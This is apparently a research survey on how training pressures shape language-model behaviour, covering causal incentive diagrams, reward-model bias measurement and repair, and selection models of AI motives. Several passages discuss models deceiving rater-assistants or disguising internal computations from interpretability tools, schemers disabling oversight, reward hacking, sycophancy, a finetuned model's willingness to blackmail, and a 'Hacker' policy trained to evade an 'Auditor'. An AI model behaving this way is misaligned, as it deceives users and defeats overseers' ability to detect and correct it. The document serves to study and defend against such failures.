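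There is a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy would change its decision after some change in the variable. One can check for this by first deleting the arrow to the decision from any observation that adds no information about the utility once the decision and the other observations are known. A response incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows still leads from the variable to the decision.

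In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the grade, but gender is assumed to have no bearing on grades. The arrow from gender to the prediction is therefore removed, leaving the path from race through school to the prediction. An optimal predictor may therefore respond to race without observing it. Removing the school from its inputs would prevent this.

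The other incentive concerns influence in the opposite direction. Write $U$ for the utility, $o$ for what the system observes, and $U_{X_d}$ for the utility that would result if decision $d$ affected the variable $X$ and everything else stayed the same. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid o]$$

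In words, the decision's effect on $X$ would make a difference to the system's utility, apart from the decision's other effects. This is possible exactly when a path leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility.

Both criteria work better for ruling incentives out than for showing that they exist. No numbers attached to the arrows can create the incentive if the path is missing. When the path is present, some numbers would create the incentive, but the real ones might not.

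### A model trained on approval

A chatbot might be trained on thumbs-up clicks from its users. A user's belief influences both the request they write and their impression of the answer. The model writes an answer from the request, the user forms an impression of it, and that impression determines the click. Any advice in the answer works or fails after the click.

| Variable | Path | Incentive the diagram allows |
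|---|---|---|
| User's belief | Belief → request → answer | To fit the answer to what the user thinks |
| User's impression | Answer → impression → click | To make the answer look good |
| Whether the advice works | Answer → result | None to control it, as no path leads on to the click |

This covers much of what went wrong with GPT-4o and needs no data, but the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentives are. The path from belief to answer would remain even if separate contractors did the rating, because they would still read the request. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worst when users rate their own conversations. That is a claim about the strength of the incentive, so only measurements can settle it.

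Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that people have to read an answer before they can judge it. The path through the rater's mind therefore exists even in a single exchange. Giving raters an AI assistant that points out errors leaves the path in place and gives the model an incentive to deceive the assistant too. Tools that read the model's internal computations have the same problem, since the model could gain by making those computations look harmless. Either measure may still make deception much harder.

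For a system that recommends posts, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, instead of on real clicks. The posts can then no longer affect the reward by changing the user's opinions. They add the condition that the model must predict what the user would click if earlier posts had not affected their opinions.

Kenton and colleagues show why this condition matters. If the predictor learned from people's past reactions, a change in how posts sway people would change the predictor, and retraining would produce a different recommender. The recommender is then adapting to how it can influence people, even though the original diagram shows no such incentive. A language model's reward model is in the same position because it learned from the choices of contractors, who could be swayed by a confident tone, for example.

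Because the same diagram fits both the safe predictor and the unsafe one, Kenton and colleagues doubt that analysts can reliably read incentives off such diagrams. They add a node for each variable's mechanism, meaning the way the variable depends on its causes. An arrow joins two mechanisms if changing one and retraining would change the other. This makes the diagrams more accurate, but to draw the arrow, the analyst must already know whether retraining would change the second mechanism, which is what the analyst hoped to learn from the diagram.

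### What nobody drew

The criteria assume a single decision, though choosing a policy for a whole task can count as one. They also assume that the analyst knows the causal links, that the policy is optimal, and that everything outside the diagram is independent random noise. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to draw causal relationships that change over time.

A causal diagram can show why an optimal policy has no incentive to write lists. The answer affects both format and correctness, but only correctness affects the reward, so no path to the reward runs through format. A policy that was always correct and never wrote a list would also be optimal. Training can still make lists more common, because it starts from a model in which they accompany correct answers.

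The criteria also cannot find a variable that is missing from the diagram, because they only trace paths between the nodes in it. An analyst studying the reward behind OpenAI's goblins might have drawn an arrow from the answer to its playfulness and another from playfulness to the score. Mentions of goblins would have no node of their own and would only be an implicit part of the first arrow. Everything the analyst concluded about playfulness could be correct and still not predict the goblins.

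Leaving something out of a causal influence diagram can make its conclusions false. If the university ran a tutoring scheme for women and the diagram omitted it, gender would help to predict grades, but the diagram would wrongly show that it doesn't. Causal influence diagrams are therefore a good way to check a planned reward for a known problem, such as manipulation of the rater, but not a way to discover new problems.

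### From incentive to intention

An incentive depends on what an optimal policy would gain, which can differ from the intention behind a particular policy's action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a test for intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it were that outcome guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were sure to grow without it.

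Experimenters can apply this test without knowing an agent's goals. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it kept running to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents trained with coins in many places changed course. The equivalent for reward hacking would be to guarantee a model the maximum reward whatever it does. A model that hacks to get the reward would no longer have a reason to, whereas one that hacks by reflex would continue.

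It is hard to guarantee an outcome for a language model without changing anything else. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 more plausibly refused because the extra sentence made the request look dangerous, but the test, taken literally, implies that it had translated the text in order to teach the user. Any experiment on the motive question has to rule out such side effects.

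### Patterns that cause their own selection

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Shlegeris, connects the training question with the motive question. It defines "cognitive patterns" as computations inside a model that influence its actions. Training strengthens or weakens these patterns according to the behaviour they produce. To predict which patterns will survive, Mallen and Shlegeris graph the possible consequences of a pattern's actions. One possible consequence is that the pattern has influence in the deployed model, and patterns whose actions lead to that influence tend to survive. In simple reinforcement learning, actions lead to that influence through reward.

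A pattern can spread through training even if it isn't aimed at the reward. Suppose a model wants to raise the reward number stored in its log files. If it can do so only by passing the tests, the real reward also rises and the motive spreads. If the model can edit the files directly, it can raise the number without raising the real reward, so the motive doesn't spread. Mallen and Shlegeris sum this up as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". In a footnote they add that the correlation has to survive the model's efforts to exploit it. The lists in the example would fail this condition. They spread as a by-product of careful work, but a pattern of putting every answer in a list would not increase the reward.

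Three families of motive do equally well in the graph:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to selection, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that selection would help them get, such as long-term power.
- Kludges are bundles of narrow drives, such as satisfying faulty tests and flattering users, which together earn a high reward.

At their best, all three produce the same behaviour in training, so a full answer to the training question would leave the motive question open. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, argues that the difference matters because the motives could lead to very different behaviour after deployment. A schemer might disable oversight once it had the chance, while a kludge tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to carry out such an unfamiliar plan competently.

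Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides the first family further, separating models that seek reward from models that seek deployment. To tell them apart, developers could truthfully offer a model a high reward for behaving badly. A reward-seeking model should accept, which would reveal its goal, while a deployment-seeking model should decline.

Which family emerges depends partly on what the network finds easy to learn. *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical version from March 2026, makes some of this explicit. If a fraction $p$ of rollouts reason about reward, with average reward $s$, and the rest average $l$, the expected reward is

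$$R = p\,s + (1 - p)\,l$$

Reward-seeking grows when $s$ exceeds $l$, just as lists grew because 0.75 exceeds 0.25. But the ordinary skills behind $l$ also improve during training, and if $l$ catches up with $s$ quickly, reward-seeking may never become established. If reasoning about reward transfers between tasks and ordinary skills do not, training on more kinds of task favours reward-seeking. The essay warns that its assumptions are unrealistic, including the assumption that every rollout either seeks reward or doesn't.

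Critics have raised several objections to the behavioural selection model:

- *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that the reward can only evaluate motives that the policy tries out during training.
- The first dangerous systems will probably be far from optimal, so their starting tendencies may matter more than which motives are fittest. This seems right, and it makes the three families a poor guide to any particular model.
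- There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which might suggest that schemers are more likely. One commenter replied that such counts prove nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn.
- Developers also shape motives through text, for instance by training a model on documents about its own character. Mallen's reply is that this too is a selection process, though perhaps a complicated one. That keeps the model general, but it predicts little until someone works out what the process selects for.

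The most serious objection is that a capable model may reflect on its motives and revise them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the original graph left out such reflection, which "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". It also predicts that motives will change after deployment, as models gain better memory and communicate with one another.

Like every causal diagram, the graph can also show only the selection pressures that someone knows about. Mallen and Shlegeris say that analysts can add other pressures, such as developers' choices between versions of a model. But a graph containing only the training reward would have missed the cooperation that Krueger and colleagues observed under population-based training.

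## Testing what a reward model responds to

The easiest of the three causal questions to test is whether an attribute raises an answer's score, because anyone who can run the reward model can edit an answer and rescore it. The hard part is changing one attribute without changing anything else.

### Long answers against short ones

A simple test for length bias compares the average score of long answers with that of short ones. The difference can reflect anything that accompanies length, such as the extra facts in long answers. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because the additional long answers will contain more facts too.

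Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the quantity that a tester wants. Let $Y(1)$ be a long answer to request $X$, and let $Y(0)$ be a short answer that is identical in every other respect. The average effect of length on the reward $R$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$$

A counterfactual pair is two answers meant to differ in only one attribute. Ordinary data rarely contain such pairs, so testers give a language model one answer and have it write the other, using an instruction such as "make this shorter and change nothing else".

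Language models do not reliably leave the rest of a text unchanged when told to edit only one attribute. GPT-4o, for example, also corrects typos. In one example from Reber and colleagues, a film review full of typos began with a vowel and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. A tester who trusted this pair would conclude that beginning with a vowel lowers an answer's score by two points.

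### Rewriting twice

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) corrects for this by rewriting the answer a second time to restore the original attribute. The tester then compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. The second rewrite of the film review began with a vowel again, still had no typos, and scored −5.6, so the measured effect of the vowel was zero.

Suppose a reward model gives a long answer a score of 2.0. A language model shortens the answer, which lowers the score to 1.2, then lengthens it again, which raises the score to 1.7. Comparing the original with the shortened answer suggests that the extra length adds 0.8. But the lengthened answer is as long as the original and scores 0.3 less, so the rewriting itself seems to have lowered the score by 0.3, perhaps by making the style blander. This reduction affects both rewritten answers, so the difference between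 them, 0.5, is a better estimate of the effect of length.

To see when the correction works, split each score into a part $a$ that depends on length and a part $e$ that depends on whatever the rewriting might disturb. The original scores $a_1 + e_0$, the shortened answer $a_0 + e_1$, and the lengthened answer $a_1 + e_2$. The two comparisons are then

$$\text{one rewrite: } (a_1 - a_0) + (e_0 - e_1) \qquad \text{two rewrites: } (a_1 - a_0) + (e_2 - e_1)$$

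If $e_1$ and $e_2$ have the same average, the error in the second comparison averages out over many answers. Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right result on average if rewriting disturbs answers in the same way in both directions and the two parts of the score simply add up. Either assumption can fail. If lengthening introduced factual mistakes that shortening does not, and those mistakes lowered the score by 0.2 points, the true effect in the example would be 0.7. Reber and colleagues claim only that the assumptions are sufficient, so only experiments can show whether the method works in practice.

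They began with cases where they knew the answer. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how starting with a vowel affected a real reward model's scores. The true effect should be about zero. As they misspelt more words, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. In another test, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that scores how positive a review is, and selected reviews so that length and positivity were increasingly correlated. RATE's estimate of the effect of length again stayed near zero, while the single rewrite's estimate drifted slightly and the simple comparison's was badly wrong.

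Simple comparisons also gave much larger effects of length than RATE did on real reward models, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation. One model, designed to reduce several biases in an earlier one, had reduced length bias less than it first appeared, and may have started penalising complex answers.

RATE is cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 reviews, but it works only for attributes that a language model can add and remove. Someone also has to judge whether the rewrites changed the intended attribute. The effect can also depend on the starting point, since shortening long answers may change scores by a different amount than lengthening short ones.

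### Length, vagueness and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewriting to compare reward models' preferences with people's. It studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 requests for each. Four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the pairs of responses, and three people voted on each pair.

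The models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7 per cent. With about 100 pairs, each figure could be off by about 10 percentage points, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. So these models do seem to have a length bias, even if simple comparisons exaggerate it in others. The models also scored the answer with more jargon higher in 47.5 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9 per cent.

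In the test for vagueness, GPT-4o rewrote answers to mention many aspects of a topic without going into detail on any of them. The models favoured the vague version in about 61 per cent of pairs and disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The researchers cast these human votes themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge. They knew what they were testing for, so this result is less reliable than the one for length.

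A reward model's strong preference is not always an error, because people may share it. The models favoured answers with lists in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but people also favoured them, and disagreed with the models on only about one pair in eight.

People chose the more flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models did so slightly less often. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, so developers who replace a reward model with such a judge could make flattery worse. Although the reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, they disagreed with the majority on 40.6 per cent of pairs, when random choices would have disagreed on about 50 per cent.

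A reward model that matches people's choices can still be unsafe to optimise, because people often like flattery. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five strong reward models were still biased towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also favoured the styles of particular language models and were sensitive to the order of answers.

These percentages also leave out the size of each preference, which training depends on. An attribute that always adds 0.02 points and one that always adds 0.2 would both win 100 per cent of otherwise equal pairs. With $\beta = 0.05$, the first multiplies the odds of the attribute by 1.5 and the second by 55. To predict the outcome of training, a developer needs both the percentage and RATE's average difference in score.

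Some of these preferences may come from small imbalances in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind the four models. When only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time, and when only one contained a list, they had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. On the rewritten pairs, having more of an attribute correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's, averaged over the five attributes.

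### Attributes nobody has named

All of these tests start from a list of attributes that the reward model might respond to. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for attributes in the preference data without such a list. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few entries in a dictionary of recurring patterns.

Movva and colleagues first turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then learns 32 patterns in these differences, of which about four are active in a typical pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a pattern is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". A second language model uses this description to label 300 pairs that GPT-5 has not seen. The researchers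 discard the description if these labels do not match the pattern. Finally, they estimate how much each remaining attribute changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

The forum post *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders* is a precursor to this idea. Its author doubted that the implementation described there could find spurious features across a large dataset without guidance, but thought it would be useful for explaining the difference between two answers.

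Movva and colleagues applied their method to seven public datasets, with some striking results:

- On LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The winning answer was often unsafe.
- In Community Alignment, a dataset about values, emphasising sustainability lowered it by 34 points. Most of the raters were on the political left or centre, and the likelier explanation is that sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked.
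- In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points.

The second result shows that an unnamed attribute can be dangerous, because a reward model trained on these choices might penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

The attributes recovered about two-thirds of the predictive power that a reward model gained from the same data, leaving about a third unexplained. As a check, Movva and colleagues compared the attributes with explanations that some raters had written. At least one of a pair's four active attributes matched the rater's explanation in 60.4 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for four inactive attributes.

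The method has two limitations. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness, so the method would miss a preference for confident errors in mathematics. They also acknowledge that it finds attributes that correlate with raters' choices but may not have caused them. They add that a model can learn an attribute whether or not it caused the choices, which is why a list of these attributes is still useful to a developer. But the list describes the data, so each attribute still needs a counterfactual test on the reward model itself.

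### Proposing explanations and testing them

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to propose possible biases in plain words and refine them over several rounds. The method found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured answers with redundant spacing or invented content, two biases that few people would have listed. Refining the proposals in rounds worked better than generating many at once and keeping the best.

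He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a model to make better proposals about what a reward model responds to. This explainer reads two answers that the reward model has scored differently and suggests specific behaviours that might explain the gap. A rewriting model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. The researchers train the explainer to prefer proposals that pass both tests.

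Testing in both directions gives some protection against rewriting errors, even though He and colleagues rewrite each answer only once. If rewriting always lowers the score by 0.3 points, removing an irrelevant behaviour will appear to lower the score, but adding it will not appear to raise the score, so the proposal fails. A behaviour with a real effect of only 0.2 points would fail too. Random errors are harder to exclude. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random and any movement in the right direction counted, a behaviour with no effect would pass both tests a quarter of the time.

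On 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, between 38 and 48 per cent of the trained explainers' proposals passed both tests, compared with 35 to 38 per cent of proposals from GPT-4o, which had no such training. More than half of the trained explainers' proposals failed even after training on exactly this test, so a plausible explanation of a score deserves little weight until someone has checked it.

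He and colleagues identified six suspected biases in one reward model from 50 pairs it had scored. They include biases toward padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details back to them, and covering more than the user asked. Two subtle ones are preferences for decisive phrasing, such as "you should expect around 70% accuracy" instead of "you can expect", and for precise statements of uncertainty. The example answer for the second claims "roughly 80–90% confidence", though nothing in the request supports the figure. Whether this preference is a bias depends on whether the stated uncertainty is justified, which can't be determined from the reward model's score.

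### Working backwards from behaviour

An outsider often has no access to the reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to reconstruct the reward by comparing answers from the model before and after reinforcement learning. This works because the tilting formula can be run in reverse:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{a constant for each request}$$

In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.2 multiplied the odds of a word by 55. The natural logarithm of 55 is about 4, and multiplying it by $\beta = 0.05$ recovers the bonus of 0.2.

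Nobody can calculate these probabilities from samples alone, so Beigi and colleagues train a network to tell the two models apart. For each request, the network receives one answer from the trained model and several from the starting model, and it is trained to score the trained model's answer highest. An ideal network's scores would match the logarithm in the formula, apart from the constant. A sparse autoencoder then splits each score into a sum of contributions from separate features. A feature is treated as suspicious if it contributes far more to known hacked answers than to ordinary ones, with a threshold of two standard deviations.

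Beigi and colleagues tested this on deliberate overoptimisation, excessive length and excessive refusal. The reconstructed reward correlated with the real one at 0.89 or higher, and the method flagged hacked answers with a precision above 90 per cent.

The reconstruction works without a list of suspected hacks, but the diagnosis needs known hacked answers, so it would miss a hack that nobody has an example of. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same policy. The reconstructed reward explains what changed in training, which may differ from what the grader scored. If training made lists more common because they accompanied correct answers, the reconstruction could reward lists even though the grader never did.

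### Searching for failures

A developer can also search for answers that the reward model scores wrongly before naming any attributes. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) start with a policy that writes good answers. At each step, they choose among its most likely next word fragments to lower the reward, which should produce a good answer with a low score. Starting with a policy trained to write bad answers and choosing fragments to raise the reward gives the opposite failure, a bad answer with a high score.

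Pathmanathan and Huang tested this on two datasets about helpfulness and safety, with about 42,500 and 75,000 training pairs. Random edits and edits based on named attributes found bad answers with high scores but mostly failed to find good answers with low scores. The guided search found both, but for bad answers it did about as well as the simpler methods and covered fewer cases. It also relies on the reward model's scores for unfinished answers, which they concede are an imperfect guide.

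A stronger way to search for failures is to train a policy to find them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a "Hacker" to get high scores from a fixed reward model and an "Auditor" to recognise the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The Hacker gets more reward when it evades the Auditor, so each produces harder examples for the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised one 8-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophancy from 34.1 to 67.6 per cent. When the researchers first retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers, the rate was 43.1 per cent, which suggests that the Hacker had found failures that matter in training.

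The method identifies exploits by looking for answers that score higher than the human-preferred answer and differ from the rejected answer in an unusual direction. An exploit that exaggerates a rater bias, such as a preference for long answers, may differ in the usual direction and so look like a genuine improvement. Adversarial search also produces only examples, so someone still has to work out what the failures have in common.

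### Ten thousand candidates

Automated discovery makes it easy to test a large number of attributes, and many of the apparent findings will then be due to chance. Researchers often call an effect significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect. If they test 10,000 attributes and none affects the reward, about 500 will still appear significant.

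Suppose 100 of the 10,000 do affect the reward, and the test detects 80 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, or 495, so 86 per cent of the 575 findings are false. Repeating the test for only these 575 on fresh answers leaves about 64 real effects and 25 false ones.

The alternative is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 5 per cent by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0005 per cent. An effect must be about 4.6 standard errors from zero instead of 2, which takes roughly five times as much data. Movva and colleagues use this correction when they check their descriptions on new pairs. They test only 32 patterns per dataset, so the correction is a small burden.

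Fresh data are still the better protection when a language model refines its proposals by looking at earlier results, because nobody can count the hypotheses it has in effect tried. They also correct inflated effect sizes. The top candidates in a large search look stronger than they are because of regressional Goodhart, so a new sample will usually show a smaller effect. But fresh data don't remove systematic errors. If the same rewriting model fixes typos in every sample, the false effect this produces will also appear in the new data.

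### Repairing the reward model

Causal reward models are designed to score answers on what makes them better, not on what merely accompanies good answers. One way to do this is to train on counterfactual pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given attribute, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the other answer. They used 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per attribute. The changes below are in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals.

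| Attribute | Change in how often the models favour it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

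The repair clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. It reduced the preference for length but may not have brought individual judgements closer to people's. Disagreement with people over flattery and lists may even have grown. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, since the models had not favoured either attribute more than people did. The design makes overcorrection likely because the added attribute always appears in the losing answer, so the models learn to penalise it when the aim was for them to ignore it. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together lowered scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, by about 0.9 per cent.

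He and colleagues repaired three reward models in the same way, using biases that their explainer had found. Scores on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose by 7.6, 8.5 and 1.0 points. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised scores by 4.6, 6.0 and 0.6 points, so more than half of each improvement came from simply having more data. General judging ability fell by 1.3 points in one model and 0.4 in another, and rose by 1.7 in the third.

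Pathmanathan and Huang corrected the failures they found and added the corrected versions to the training data, starting from the 5 per cent of pairs they expected to be most influential. They compared this with RRM, a causal method from 2025 that works within the existing preference data. On average, their models were more robust than RRM's to padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings.

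Because retraining is expensive, some methods correct the reward model while it runs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) presents one such method, CIRM, which covers length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the request. CIRM finds the neurons whose activity is most strongly correlated with each attribute on 500 examples, then fixes them at their median values whenever the model scores an answer. This affects less than 2 per cent of the neurons. Two answers of different lengths then produce the same activity in these neurons, so length can no longer affect the score through them.

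CIRM's name overstates what the method does, since it chooses the neurons by correlation. A neuron that responds to thoroughness will often be active for long answers, and holding it fixed would discard useful information. The gains on tests of reward models were also tiny. When the better answer was the shorter one, CIRM raised the accuracy of a reward model called FsfairX from 77.9 to 78.0 per cent. Subtracting points for length instead raised it to 85.1, but lowered accuracy from 95.1 to 93.5 when the better answer was longer, a trade-off that CIRM avoided mostly because it changed very little.

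The repair improved the policies more. Shinoda and colleagues used a repaired 2-billion-parameter reward model to label training data for Llama 3. The resulting policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 37.5 to 41.9 per cent. Its answers were no shorter, so the improvement did not come from making them more concise. With Gemma 2 as the policy, the same repair raised the adjusted win rate by only 0.4 points and slightly lowered two other scores.

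*BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the reward model's last layer, which turns internal activity into a score, and chooses which biases to correct for each new dataset. Across five reward models, it improved results on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, outperforming two methods that involve retraining. Fein and colleagues found that some biases resist any linear correction, which limits what such edits can do.

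All these repairs leave other biases in place. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure. Under the tilting formula, this should depend on what the developer holds fixed. If two attributes occur independently and each adds a separate bonus, removing one bonus at a fixed $\beta$ leaves the odds of the other attribute unchanged. But if the developer trains until the policy has drifted a set distance from the starting model, all of that drift will now go toward the remaining biases.

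Better test scores for a reward model also don't guarantee a better policy. A reward model with 70 billion parameters scored highest on both of the reward-model benchmarks that Shinoda and colleagues used, but policies trained on its labels often did worse than policies trained on labels from much smaller models that had one of the corrections applied.

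## Finding the training pressures that make a behaviour more common

Developers usually combine several rewards and many kinds of task, and any of them may have made a behaviour more common. Knowing what a reward model responds to is therefore not enough to explain why the behaviour spread. To fix the right reward or task, developers need to know how much each contributed.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Most arguments about which traits training favours have been qualitative, and the researchers want measurements that can test those arguments. They report that experiments across reinforcement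 learning pipelines support the framework.

Their larger aim is to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can remove the cause. To do this, developers need to know what would happen if they changed the training, and numbers that add up to the observed change are not enough to predict that.

### Dividing up one update

The gap between adding up and predicting already appears in a basic split that needs only the tilting formula, not Apollo's framework. Let $q$ be the share of answers with some trait, and let $z$ be 1 for answers that have it and 0 for the rest. A small update of an unrestricted policy, with step size $\eta$, changes the share by about

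$$\Delta q \approx \eta \operatorname{Cov}(r, z) = \eta\, q(1-q)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

where $\bar r_1$ is the average reward with the trait and $\bar r_0$ the average without it. If the reward is a sum of components, the covariance is the sum of their covariances, so each component gets its own share of the change.

Suppose a policy writes ten programs and adds the comment "I have double-checked this" to four of them. The reward is the sum of a unit-test result, a reward model's score and a length penalty. With $\eta = 0.1$, the update is as follows.

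| Component | Average with the comment | Average without it | Change in the comment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.60 points |
| Reward model | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.48 points |
| Length penalty | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.24 points |
| Total | 1.15 | 0.80 | +0.84 points |

The share rises from 40 per cent to 40.84 per cent. The unit tests contribute the most to this rise, even though they ignore comments. Perhaps this is because the comment accompanies careful work, as the lists did in the earlier example.

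Each row therefore records an association between the comment and a score, but it also supports a causal prediction about removing that score from the update. For example, if the developers dropped the unit tests and kept the same ten programs, the rise would be 0.60 points smaller. The unit test row does not show that adding the comment to a program would raise its test score. Whether adding the comment would raise the reward model's score is an open question that counterfactual pairs could settle.

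The prediction also gets worse as training continues. Without the unit tests, the policy would soon write different programs, and the reward model would score those differently. Adding up the rows over a thousand updates therefore explains the run that took place but doesn't predict how training would have gone without the tests. Even within one update, some algorithms divide each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, so removing a component changes the divisor and with it every other row.

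A real network also shares its parameters between answers and between tasks. If $A_i$ is the amount by which rollout $y_i$ beats the average, a small step on $n$ rollouts changes the trait's share by about

$$\Delta q \approx \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_i A_i \,\big(\nabla q \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y_i)\big)$$

Here $\nabla q$ is the direction in parameter space that increases the trait fastest, and $\nabla \log \pi(y_i)$ is the direction that makes rollout $i$ more likely. When the two directions align, rewarding the rollout makes the trait more common, even if the rollout doesn't show the trait. So a reward on one task can spread a habit to tasks where the reward never applies, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's goblins.

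### When the numbers predict anything

The Price equation is an exact decomposition, but it predicts nothing by itself. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) calls the equation's forms "simply notational descriptions for change". They hold for every training run by definition, so a run that satisfies them is not evidence for anything. To forecast, a developer has to measure the terms early and hope that they stay roughly the same.

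If the gap of 0.35 between programs with the comment and programs without it lasted for 100 updates, the odds of the comment would grow by a factor of $e^{3.5}$, or about 33, and the share of programs with it would reach 96 per cent. If every program passed the tests from the fiftieth update on, the gap would shrink to 0.10 and the share would end at 86 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that such gaps can last. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* tracked reasoning patterns during reinforcement learning and found that each pattern's success rate stayed relatively stable, while training changed how often the model used it. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that choosing among existing strategies can matter more than getting better at them. It also found that training can lead the model to use different strategies, all seen in pretraining, for different problems. A strategy might therefore become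 more common on one kind of problem and disappear on another, which a single average gap would hide.

*PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, uses the Price equation to divide every training update into a selection term, which reweights sequences the policy already produces, and a transmission term, which moves the policy towards new ones. It treats the balance between them as a warning sign of reward hacking. A language model's developers would also want to know whether training is amplifying an old habit or producing a new one, since only an old habit could have shown up in early samples.

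### Removing a reward and training again

To test directly whether part of a reward made a behaviour more common, developers train two copies of the starting model, one with the full reward and one without that part, and keep everything else fixed. They then compare how often the two models show the behaviour. Unlike the sums above, this comparison includes every later effect of removing that part.

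These comparisons are expensive because each one needs another training run. Testing five components one at a time takes six runs, counting the one with the full reward, and testing every combination takes 32.

Removing rewards in combination can reveal effects that removing them one at a time would miss. Suppose a trait starts in 1 per cent of answers, and two rewards each add 0.4 to the score of any answer with it. With $\beta = 0.05$, the tilting formula puts the trait in nearly every answer. With either reward removed, the trait still appears in 97 per cent. A developer who removed each reward in turn would conclude that neither mattered much, even though either reward alone is enough to make the trait common.

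In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind describe a similar problem with finetuning data. They studied traits that a Gemini model had picked up from supervised finetuning, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They found small sets of prompts for which having a different "teacher" model write the answers removed both traits, but dropping the prompts altogether did not.

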